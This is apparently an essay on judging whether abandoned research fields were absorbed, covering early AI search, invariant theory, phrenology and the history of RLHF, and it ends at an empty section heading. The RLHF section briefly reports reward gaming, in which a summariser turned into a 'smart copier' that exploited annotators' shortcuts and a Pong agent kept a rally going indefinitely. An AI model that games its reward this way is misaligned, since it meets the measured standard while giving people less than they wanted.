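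By the definitions used for dissolved fields, these methods are absorbed, although a small specialty still studies heuristic search under its own name.

### Testing the goal

A fair test of whether a field reached its goal is based on what its researchers said they would achieve, including any deadline. The criteria for success should be set before looking at later events, because it is easy to adjust them afterwards. Newell and Simon recognized this when they wrote that low enough aspirations guarantee success and high enough ones guarantee failure. If somebody did reach the goal, it also matters whether the field's own methods got them there.

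The four forecasts are unusually easy to test because they came with a date. None of them had clearly come true by 1967.

| Forecast for 1967 | Closest later event | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | Alpha-beta search on special hardware |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a person had posed it | Automated search for proofs |
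| Computer writes music that critics value | No agreed date | Various |
| Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | By 1976, partly true in cognitive psychology | Models of symbol processing |

The last row relies on Newell and Simon, who had a stake in the claim. They reported that such models dominated the study of problem solving and long-term memory. Even by their account, the change covered only part of psychology.

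Chess came closest to the forecast, but 30 years late and through a method that Newell and Simon had played down. In 1976 they called brute-force search a "much less promising direction" than it had once seemed, and they expected strong play to depend on recognising some 50,000 patterns. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. Although it also contained a good deal of chess knowledge, it was much closer to brute force than to a grandmaster's search of a hundred branches. Search, the field's own tool, therefore fulfilled one of the field's forecasts without confirming its theory of how experts think.

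The larger goal, a machine that could handle the full range of human problems, had no deadline, so its supporters could always say it was only delayed. But the theory also implied that programs like GPS were progress toward that goal, which can be checked. By Newell and Simon's own count in 1976, few programs performed at an expert level. Chess programs played like competent amateurs, and programs that had to see, understand speech or move a robot were nowhere near human performance. Three years earlier, the mathematician James Lighthill had told Britain's main science funder that AI's methods failed outside small problems because the number of possibilities exploded.

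Someone also had to describe each problem to GPS in a suitable form, which was often the hardest part. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a draughtboard from which two diagonally opposite corners are missing. The problem is to determine whether 31 tiles, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try arrangements for a very long time, but a person may notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works. The insight is a new description of the problem, and Newell and Simon called the discovery of such descriptions "largely unexplored territory".

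Newell seems to have agreed that the goal had not yet been met. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences, his colleague Simon writes that Newell turned increasingly to the limitations that kept the early models from becoming a wholly general theory of mind. Newell was still working on this problem at the end of his career, through a system called Soar.

### The AI effect

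AI researchers have long complained that people stop counting a task as intelligence once a computer can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. McCorduck noted in her history of the field that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good draughts, critics answered that it wasn't really thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people dismiss it as mere computation. If the AI effect is common, the public record of AI consists mostly of unsolved problems, because the solved ones have moved to other subjects.

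The tools of early AI search did lose the AI label. Few drivers think of their navigation as artificial intelligence, although a shortest-path search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance was an AI result in 1968. A historian who counted only what people still call AI would miss route finding and circuit checking.

But people can also use the complaint to excuse promises that nobody kept. Relabelling explains why A*, which worked, is now considered ordinary software instead of AI. It doesn't make GPS a success, because GPS failed to understand speech for reasons unrelated to how critics defined speech.

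Chess is harder to judge because opinions about it did change. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, many people concluded that chess had never required general intelligence. Some of them were probably changing the standard because a machine had met it. Others had learned something from the result, since Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Researchers had chosen chess because they expected a solution to carry over to other problems. When Deep Blue's solution largely did not, it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of general ability.

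One way to tell the two apart is to look at what the critic said beforehand. Someone who in 1990 named chess as proof of machine thought and then withdrew it after the match should explain the change, but someone who had always asked for one program that could cope with many unfamiliar tasks has no change to explain. Researchers who promised general intelligence and later pointed to better route finding should also explain the change.

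### Does later AI vindicate the original claim?

McCarthy noted that the ideas that worked for chess were inadequate for Go, a board game with far more possible moves. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol four games to one. It used tree search guided by two neural networks. One suggested promising moves and the other estimated the chance of winning from a position. The networks had learned to do this from human games and from the program's games against itself.

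The program repeatedly follows a line of play down the tree. In the 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's initial rating of the move, N is the number of times the program has searched the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.4 and 80 trials scores 0.60. A move with a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.3 and 15 trials scores 0.69, so the program examines the second move next, even though its average result is lower.

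Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. DeepMind's researchers rated it at about 5,200 with search and about 3,100 without it, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins. The network had also learned by imitating the moves that its search recommended. This supports Newell and Simon's general picture, in which a selective generator and a test work together, but not the programming practice of their time, because nobody wrote down the rules that made AlphaGo selective.

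Search has a more mixed record in language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried a tree search like AlphaGo's while developing its reasoning model R1, but had abandoned it. There were far too many possible continuations, and the researchers could not train a system to evaluate unfinished answers well enough. They instead rewarded the model for correct final answers, and it learned to write long solutions, sometimes going back to correct its mistakes.

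Search has worked better where a computer can check candidates easily. Two systems show this, and both use what Newell and Simon called generate-and-test. AlphaProof, whose design Google DeepMind published in 2025, searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program verifies every step. AlphaEvolve, announced the same year, has language models propose changes to a computer program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dates from 1969.

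Later successes such as R1 are little evidence for the original theory, even if a defender can describe them in its terms. R1 generates symbol structures and modifies them until it has an answer, which is close to what the heuristic search hypothesis describes, and every neural network runs on a digital computer, the standard example of a physical symbol system. But if this is enough, the theory covers almost any program that tries something and checks it. The theory's more specific claim was that researchers could reach general intelligence by writing general heuristics for manipulating symbols. Systems whose judgement comes from training on large amounts of data don't support that claim, even if one of them counts as generally intelligent.

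By 1976, Newell and Simon expected expert programs to need very large stores of knowledge, which was closer to the later approach than their view in 1957. They still did not foresee where most of that knowledge would come from. In their 1957 speech, they predicted that heuristic programs would soon help with problems such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where an executive searches for words instead of numbers. A language model can now write a serviceable draft, mainly by using patterns learned from existing text and from people's comparisons of its answers (RLHF), and usually without searching a tree of alternatives.

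## Problems left behind and successes claimed afterwards

A historian can wrongly call a dissolved field absorbed in two ways. They may see that other fields took its tools but miss that those fields dropped its questions, which is an easy mistake to make about invariant theory. They may also call a failed field absorbed because one of its ideas resembles something scientists now believe, as people easily do with phrenology.

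### Questions that a successor drops

Kuhn loss occurs when a new research tradition drops questions or explanations that were part of the earlier one. It is named after Thomas Kuhn, who described such losses in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One of his examples came from chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it when it burns. They thought a metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy powder, and that smelting an ore with charcoal added the phlogiston. This explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, because they thought all metals contained phlogiston, which made them shiny and easy to shape.

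Antoine Lavoisier replaced this theory with one in which a metal takes up oxygen when it burns. His chemistry treated metals as elements with no common ingredient, so it could not explain why they resemble one another, and chemists stopped asking. Kuhn pointed out that they had lost both the question and an answer to it, but added that the loss was not permanent, because twentieth-century scientists took up such questions again. Physicists now explain the shine of metals by electrons that move freely through them.

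Lavoisier's followers were right to give up phlogiston, and nobody in 1800 could have found the modern answer. A Kuhn loss therefore need not be anyone's mistake, but it is easy to overlook. A historian checking what the new chemists had kept would have found nearly everything still in use, including the furnaces, balances and smelting recipes. To notice the missing question, the historian would have to know what the older chemists had wanted to explain.

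### What an invariant is

Invariant theory left mathematicians with both tools and unanswered questions. It deals with expressions such as ax² + bxy + cy², whose discriminant, b² − 4ac, is familiar from the school formula for quadratic equations. Suppose somebody changes coordinates by replacing x with X + Y and y with Y. The expression becomes

aX² + (2a + b)XY + (a + b + c)Y²

and its discriminant is now

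(2a + b)² − 4a(a + b + c) = 4a² + 4ab + b² − 4a² − 4ab − 4ac = b² − 4ac.

For example, when x² + 5xy + 6y² becomes X² + 7XY + 12Y², two of the three coefficients change, but the discriminant is still 1.

Some substitutions multiply the discriminant by a fixed number. Replacing x with 2X and leaving y alone makes it four times as large, whatever a, b and c are. Mathematicians still count the discriminant as an invariant because the multiplier depends only on the substitution. The multiplier is the square of the substitution's determinant, which measures how much the substitution stretches areas. The discriminant is useful because it is zero exactly when the expression is a constant times a perfect square, and that property doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

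Parshall (2024), in *A Convergence of Paths*, follows the subject from its beginnings. Carl Friedrich Gauss had noticed the behaviour of the discriminant in 1801 while working on whole numbers. George Boole studied the general problem in 1841, and Arthur Cayley, a young Cambridge mathematician, read Boole's paper and extended it. For the fourth-degree expression ax⁴ + 4bx³y + 6cx²y² + 4dxy³ + ey⁴, Cayley and Boole found two new invariants:

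I = ae − 4bd + 3c²

J = ace + 2bcd − ad² − b²e − c³

The discriminant of this expression turned out to be I³ − 27J², so anyone who knows I and J can calculate it. In 1846 Cayley set out what he saw as the central problem, which was to find all the invariants of any given expressions. He foresaw "very great difficulties" in working out which invariants were independent and how the others followed from them.

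### Hilbert's theorems

A complete answer is possible only if a finite list of invariants generates all the others. Cayley believed in 1856 that some lists were infinite. According to *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016), Paul Gordan corrected him in 1868 by proving that every expression in two variables has a finite list, and his proof showed how to construct the list. Gordan then tried for twenty years to extend the result to more variables but failed.

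David Hilbert did so in 1888 by a different route. He first proved that in any collection of polynomials, however large, a finite number of them is enough to express the rest. Applied to the collection of all invariants, this means that some f₁, …, fₖ exist such that any other invariant f can be written as

f = p₁f₁ + … + pₖfₖ

where the multipliers p₁, …, pₖ are polynomials that may not be invariants themselves. If there are only finitely many substitutions to consider, a mathematician can apply each of them to both sides and take the average. The invariants stay the same, and the averaged multipliers become invariants of lower degree than f. Repeating the argument on the multipliers lowers the degree again, until f₁, …, fₖ are the only invariants needed. Cayley's problem involves infinitely many substitutions, so Hilbert replaced the average with a method of differentiation that Cayley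 himself had invented.

The proof shows that the list is finite but not what is on it. Gordan supposedly called this theology, not mathematics. *On cyclic invariants of the free associative algebra* (Boumova and Drensky, 2026) points out that the earliest report of the remark dates from 25 years later, after Gordan's death, and that he may have meant it as praise or a joke. In 1893 Hilbert published a second paper with a method that could, in principle, produce the list.

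Hilbert solved only part of the main problem of invariant theory as Cayley stated it in 1846. Cayley's problem was to find all the invariants, and Hilbert proved that a finite list generates them but did not give the list. Finiteness became the leading question only later, while Gordan and others worked on it. The common claim that Hilbert ended the subject by solving its main problem relies on this later version of the problem.

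Other mathematicians took up the general methods. Kogan (2023), in *Invariants*, writes that Hilbert's work ended the classical period and stimulated the rapid growth of modern algebra, representation theory and algebraic geometry. But few people in those fields wanted complete lists for particular expressions. Emmy Noether, who took her doctorate under Gordan in 1907, listed 331 invariants and related expressions for a single type of fourth-degree formula. She soon gave up such calculations and became one of the founders of abstract algebra. In 1930, algebraists used Hilbert's theorem every day, but hardly anyone was still working on Cayley's question, so a historian could have called invariant theory absorbed but would have been right only about its methods.

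### Fisher's explanation of the death

The sociologist Charles Fisher used invariant theory as a case study in *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966). Fisher's *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967) compares the careers of the British, American and German specialists. Scientists usually explain the decline of a theory by its content, for instance by saying that its problems were solved or had become too computational. Fisher thought that such judgements are themselves part of a dispute between groups of mathematicians, which ends only when one of the groups disappears. In his view, invariant theory died because its specialists left too few successors to continue the work.

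He also noted that a new professor of physics often works on much the same problems as the previous one, while a new professor of mathematics often works on very different ones. A mathematical specialty with only a few professors can therefore vanish from a university when one of them retires.

Walter Whiteley described something similar in a mailing-list post, *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories* (1999). He wrote a thesis on invariant theory under the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, and called it "a truly dead field" when he entered it. He left when he realised that almost nobody was interested in what he might write, and published part of his thesis twenty years later, after other mathematicians had begun to want such results. He also repeats a story about the death of Herbert Turnbull, supposedly the last of the invariant theorists. Rota visited Turnbull's university and was told he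 could box up whatever he liked from the office, because nobody there was interested in it. The story has probably changed in the telling, since Whiteley places the office in Edinburgh but Turnbull's chair was at St Andrews.

The lack of successors is a plausible cause of invariant theory's decline, but it could also have been an effect. Students may have stayed away because Hilbert had made the old calculations look less worthwhile. To tell which, Fisher would have needed to compare invariant theory with other specialties, and a hostile reviewer of his 1966 paper complained that he never did. The reviewer suggested calculus as taught seventy years earlier, which had become unsatisfactory; the calculus of variations, which had become part of functional analysis; and analytic number theory, which had for the moment exhausted its methods. Mathematicians might call any of these dead, but for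 different reasons.

The reviewer also thought that Fisher had missed what really died. Essential parts of invariant theory had passed into other disciplines, but not the "symbolic method", a shorthand that German mathematicians used to generate invariants. They wrote ax² + bxy + cy² as if it were a perfect square, (α₁x + α₂y)², so that a stands for α₁², b for 2α₁α₂ and c for α₂². With a second pair of symbols, β₁ and β₂, for the same expression, they could write

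(α₁β₂ − α₂β₁)² = ac − b²/2 + ca = −½(b² − 4ac).

A substitution only multiplies the bracket on the left by its determinant, so the right-hand side must be an invariant. The method's users could produce more invariants by writing down more brackets, without checking each one by hand. The reviewer admitted that the method would have died out anyway because it had too few uses, but imagined that a genius might one day find new uses for it.

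Parshall questions whether invariant theory died at all, and the title of her 1990 article, *The One-Hundredth Anniversary of the Death of Invariant Theory?*, ends in a question mark. Her later paper notes that the usual story has Hilbert killing the subject in 1890 or 1893, whereas Fisher pronounced it dead only by the 1920s. On Fisher's dating, mathematicians kept working on the subject for some thirty years after Hilbert had supposedly finished it. The judgment also depends on the tradition, because Cayley and his British colleagues calculated invariants directly, while the Germans around Gordan used the symbolic method. Hilbert's theorem settled Gordan's question but did not give Cayley's successors the lists of invariants they wanted.

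### What the revival changes

David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory*, the book that did most to revive the subject, appeared in 1965, a year before Fisher announced the subject's death. Mumford wanted to build moduli spaces, in which each point represents one type of geometric object. Cayley's two invariants, I and J, give a simple example. A fourth-degree expression in x and y is zero at four points on a line, if complex numbers are allowed. A substitution with determinant D multiplies both I³ and J² by D¹², so the ratio I³/J² stays the same. Two sets of four different points can be turned into each other by a substitution exactly when their ratios agree, so the ratio is a coordinate on the moduli space of such sets.

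However, invariants cannot distinguish some nonzero expressions from the expression 0. For example, replacing x with tX and y with Y/t turns x³y into t²X³Y, which shrinks towards zero as t does. The determinant of this substitution is 1, so every invariant must keep the same value as t shrinks, and that value must therefore be zero. Hilbert had studied such cases in his 1893 paper, and Mumford used Hilbert's ideas to decide which objects to leave out so that the rest form a well-behaved space.

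*Mumford's influence on the moduli theory of algebraic varieties* traces the problem Mumford was working on to Bernhard Riemann's work on curves in 1857, so it did not come from Cayley or Gordan. In *An Elementary Theorem in Geometric Invariant Theory*, Mumford (1961) said his purpose was to construct a moduli space of curves. This part of the revival therefore looks more like a late absorption, in which algebraic geometers used a seventy-year-old tool to answer a question of their own.

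Other mathematicians brought back more of the original subject. Kung and Rota (1984) compared invariant theory, "pronounced dead at the turn of the century", to a phoenix, and used combinatorics to revive the symbolic method. In 1993 Bernd Sturmfels took an algorithmic approach, which Kemper (2024), in *Invariant Theory*, counts as the subject's third lease of life. His approach came closest to Cayley's question, because a computer can now produce many of the lists that Gordan's generation could not have calculated by hand.

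Boumova and Drensky still work on lists of this kind. They show, for instance, that any polynomial in x, y and z that stays the same when x is replaced by y, y by z and z by x can be built from x + y + z, xy + yz + zx, xyz and x²y + y²z + z²x. Their main results concern variables for which the order of multiplication matters. The subject was supposedly already dead when Margarete Wolf opened that topic in 1936, and when Masayoshi Nagata showed in 1959 that for some infinite groups of substitutions no finite list is enough.

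Later mathematicians found the field's questions worth asking, so the earlier lack of successors was poor evidence about the questions themselves. The revival does not refute Fisher's account of the people, because Whiteley's experience suggests that the chain of teachers and students had largely broken. Mathematicians may also have been right to stop. Kung and Rota say that the language of modern algebra developed during the field's long period of neglect, and without it and computers, another forty years of work by hand might have achieved little. The revival is also weak evidence that most abandoned specialties deserve another try, because people write mostly about the ones that came back.

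Supporters of a revived field may also claim too much for it. Rota (2001), in *What is invariant theory, really?*, counts Lie theory, algebraic geometry, differential algebra and algebraic combinatorics among the descendants of invariant theory. But Kogan writes that Sophus Lie wanted to extend Galois theory, which deals with polynomial equations, to differential equations. Lie's work overlapped with invariant theory, but that alone does not make it a descendant. Rota had spent years trying to restore the subject's reputation, so his claim is worth checking against what Lie and others said they were doing.

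### Phrenology and the parts of the brain

Phrenology is harder to judge by its surviving ideas, because it failed and yet contained one that scientists now accept. Its founder, the physician Franz Joseph Gall, believed that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for one of 27 faculties, such as caution, pride or the love of one's children. He thought that a larger organ meant a stronger faculty and that the skull took the shape of the brain beneath it, so a trained person could read someone's character by feeling the bumps on their head.

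Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, tested this on brain scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from the UK Biobank, a large medical study. They discarded the brain from each image and measured the curvature of the scalp at 40,962 points. Then they looked for questionnaire answers and test results that could stand in for Gall's faculties. The number of sexual partners represented the "impulse to propagation", and eating beef represented the faculty of murder and meat-eating. They found stand-ins for 23 faculties but dropped 12 because the numbers were too low, for example when few volunteers had the relevant jobs.

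Testing 11 faculties at 40,962 points on the head required about 450,000 comparisons. If head shape had no connection with character, about 22,500 of them would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. Parker Jones and colleagues corrected for this, which they believe phrenologists never did, and found no significant effect anywhere.

They chose the stand-ins partly as a joke, so the result is weak evidence about any single faculty. For example, a person can enjoy beef without being violent. Their other test avoids this weakness because it compared the curvature of the scalp with the folding of the brain below it. Folding explained at most about 2.5% of the variation in curvature at any point. The caption reporting this contains contradictory figures, and 2.5% is the more generous reading. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone could learn much about a healthy brain by feeling the skull.

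Neither test concerned the idea that different parts of the brain do different things, which is now central to neuroscience. The table separates this idea from the rest of Gall's doctrine.

| Phrenological claim | Later finding |
|---|---|
| Different parts of the brain have different functions | Broadly correct |
| The functions are faculties such as pride and caution | A few, such as arithmetic, have rough modern equivalents |
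| A larger part means a stronger faculty | At most a weak tendency |
| The skull shows the local shape of the brain | Wrong in healthy people |
| The organ of language lies below the eye | Wrong: the main language areas are roughly around the ear |

A defender who starts with the first row can present phrenology as an early form of neuroscience, and can make the details fit too. In 1998 doctors stimulated a part of a patient's brain near Gall's organ of mirth, and the patient laughed. Parker Jones and colleagues think this was probably a coincidence, and coincidences are easy to find on a crowded chart. If a chart divides the head into 27 equal areas and researchers later find the 27 matching functions in random places, the chance that at least one falls in its predicted area is 1 − (26/27)²⁷, or about 64%.

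Parker Jones and colleagues also list modern brain studies of functions that resemble four of phrenology's faculties. Two of the brain regions they list, the basal ganglia and the nucleus accumbens, lie too deep in the brain to raise a bump on the skull.

### Whether localisation came from phrenology

The decisive evidence for localisation came from patients with brain damage. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost almost all his speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described a second language area, further back. Both men studied the brain directly, without relying on Gall's assumption about the skull, and the areas they found contradicted the phrenologists' charts.

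But a line of people connected Gall to Broca. The physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, who admired Gall, had argued since 1825 that damage to the front of the brain takes away speech. His son-in-law Ernest Auburtin defended this view at a learned society in Paris in 1861, and Broca examined his patient partly to test it. Phrenologists had also kept localisation under discussion while Pierre Flourens's animal experiments seemed to show that the upper brain works as a whole.

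Phrenologists deserve some credit for asking whether different mental abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but very little for their answer. Other researchers would probably have discovered localisation without them, if somewhat later, because doctors kept seeing patients who had lost one ability but not others. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig, who did not draw on phrenological skull charts, made a dog's limbs move by stimulating particular parts of its brain.

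Phrenology may also have done harm by discrediting localisation, the idea that the brain has specialised parts. A reviewer in Edinburgh called phrenology "a piece of thorough quackery from beginning to end" in 1815. He was right to reject skull reading, but he also wrongly rejected localisation, arguing that surgeons and accidents had removed pieces from almost every region of the brain without affecting the mind.

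### Choosing the essential part afterwards

Philosophers of science debate a general version of this problem. Scientific realists hold that a theory that makes successful predictions is probably at least partly true. Their critics point to successful theories that scientists later rejected. Many realists reply that scientists kept the parts of those theories that were responsible for the success and rejected only the rest.

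Kyle Stanford objected to this reply in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Realists use present theory to decide which parts of a past theory were true, and they often use the same present theory to decide which parts produced its success. The two judgments are then bound to agree, whatever the past theory was like, so their agreement is no evidence that the scientists of the time were on the right track.

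A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a typical discarded theory made ten claims, each with an independent 20% chance of matching what scientists believe a century later. On average only two claims match, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A historian who picks the essential claim afterwards can therefore report that it survived in about 89% of cases, compared with 20% for a historian who has to pick it in advance.

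The philosopher Stathis Psillos argued in *Scientific Realism* (1999) that one can identify which parts of a theory contributed to its success by examining how scientists used it, without asking which parts survived. In his view, a claim contributed to a successful prediction if scientists could not have derived the prediction without it or a reasonable substitute.

Psillos's best-known case is the caloric theory, according to which heat is a fluid. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed of sound as √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C this gives about 280 metres a second, but sound travels at about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave squeezes the air and warms it, and passes too quickly for the heat to escape. Accounting for this warming multiplies P by about 1.4, which brings the result to about 331. Laplace believed in caloric, but Psillos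 argues that the calculation requires only that the heat stays where it is, whether or not it is a fluid. He adds that several scientists of the time were cautious about whether heat was a fluid.

Other philosophers dispute this history. Hasok Chang has argued that caloric theorists relied on the fluid for some of their best explanations. Stanford also doubts that scientists can tell which of their own assumptions a theory's success depends on. For example, James Clerk Maxwell thought that light waves must have a medium to travel in, but later physicists kept his equations and dropped the medium.

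These objections matter most to realists, who want to know which parts of today's theories will last. A historian of a dissolved field has the easier task of identifying its essential claims without choosing them by their later success. Psillos's question of how people used an idea at the time helps with this, even if the answer is sometimes uncertain. A phrenologist who examined a client felt the head, found a bump, looked up its meaning on a chart and described the client's character. The idea that the brain has specialised parts could not have produced such a reading on its own. The reading depended on the claims about the skull and the chart, which failed.

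### Fixing the central claims first

The safeguard is to list a field's central claims and questions from its own documents before looking for its descendants. For phrenology, a textbook such as George Combe's *Elements of Phrenology* would make skull reading a central claim, so nobody could later replace it with the localisation of brain function. For invariant theory, Cayley's statement of 1846 would make the search for complete lists of invariants a central question, so nobody could treat Hilbert's finiteness theorem as the whole answer. Likewise, a defender of cybernetics could not substitute its useful methods for its universal claim. Search is an easier case because Newell and Simon stated their hypotheses as claims that evidence could refute.

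Founders exaggerate when they need money or recruits, so they may promise more in their manifestos than anyone in the field seriously expected. Textbooks, examination papers and ordinary research articles are a useful check because they show what members spent their time on and what students had to accept. If the manifesto and the daily work differ, the historian should record both.

Members of a field can also change their goals for good reasons. Invariant theorists moved from finding lists to proving that lists were finite, and a historian who used only the 1846 statement would miss this later question, which mattered a great deal to them. Historians should therefore date each claim and count a change as progress only if members announced it before they knew how the old claim would turn out. If members shrink a goal after repeated failures, the change is a retreat, even if they reach the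 smaller goal.

Valuable by-products should still be recorded under the rule, but in a separate entry, because they show that the field produced something useful without showing that its central claims were right.

The person who chooses the documents usually knows what became of the field, so hindsight can still influence the choice. One remedy is to have a sympathiser and a critic separately list the field's claims from the same early documents, and to treat the claims that appear on both lists as central. The task is easier for a field that is still active, because its members can write the list themselves before anyone knows which parts other fields will keep.

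## Learning from human preferences: from alignment research to standard training

Alignment researchers are still active, so a historian can take their aims from what they wrote before anyone knew the outcome. One of their methods has already become a standard tool, much as A* did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and engineers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up in 2017, and since 2022 companies have trained chatbots with it or a method derived from it.

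### What the work was for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but it is unclear what formula would describe a well-scrambled egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that a simple formula often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without giving people what they want. They looked for a method that worked when people could recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Non-experts had to be able to use the method, and it had to handle large problems without taking much of their time.

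They also connected the problem to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They wrote that being able to communicate our actual objectives to such systems would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". The announcements that came with the paper also stressed safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described removing the need for hand-written goals as one step towards safe AI. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) called the result important because getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

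The 2017 documents therefore contain a narrow goal, to teach a machine a task through human judgements, and a broad one, to have powerful AI systems serve what people really value. The researchers claimed only to have made progress towards the broad goal.

### How the method works

RLHF starts with an annotator picking the better of two answers to the same question. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

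Researchers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number, r. The difference between two of these numbers predicts which answer a person will choose:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The prediction is 50% if the rewards are equal and about 73% if a's reward is higher by 1. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on a similar principle, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the usual chess scale.

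Researchers fit the network by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), averaged over all comparisons. The loss for a comparison is 0.31 when the reward for the annotator's chosen answer is 1 higher than the reward for the other answer, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward would not change any of the predictions.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

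R = r(y) − β log[π(y)/ρ(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, ρ(y) is the probability that the original model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.23. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people have compared, so a model that moves too far from the original may learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same answer every time.

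In theory, the best model under this formula gives each answer y with a probability proportional to ρ(y)e^(r(y)/β). The table shows the result for a model that originally gave answers a and b equally often.

| Reward gap in favour of a | People who prefer a | Model gives a if β = 0.5 | Model gives a if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99% |
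| 1 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Training to the optimum with a weak penalty turns a modest majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour. Real training usually stops earlier but pushes in the same direction.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

Learning from preferences began outside alignment research. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group worked on small problems, with features chosen by hand. Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, but a program simulated the human answers. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to make the approach work with modern neural networks and real people.

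The annotators compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one with access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the system beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because annotators gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, it never got beyond the first level.

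The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. A reward formula they spent two hours writing produced less elegant backflips.

People reviewed only about 0.1% of what the systems did, according to the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues. For an Atari game, labour cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and computing cost about $25. But the feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected it only at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

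*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In one task, the model had to continue a story in a vividly descriptive style. Annotators made 5,000 comparisons, choosing the best of four continuations each time. After the model was trained on these choices, annotators preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

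Summarisation went less well, as the model met the annotators' standard but not the one the researchers had in mind. After 60,000 comparisons, it became what the researchers called a "smart copier", taking 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles straight from the article. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, although they liked the article's first three sentences even better. The researchers had told them to penalise errors but not copying, and suspected that some annotators simply checked for copied sentences because this was quick.

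A programming error in the same project illustrates a similar point. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of the labelling problem by collecting comparisons in batches and keeping in close contact with the annotators. The annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for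 a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the benefit of feedback came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the advantage that a 6.7-billion-parameter version had over a model of the same size trained by imitation.

Long Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method to instructions of all kinds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they report that annotators preferred the answers of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3's instructions included worked examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model related to InstructGPT, in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

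### How the method has changed

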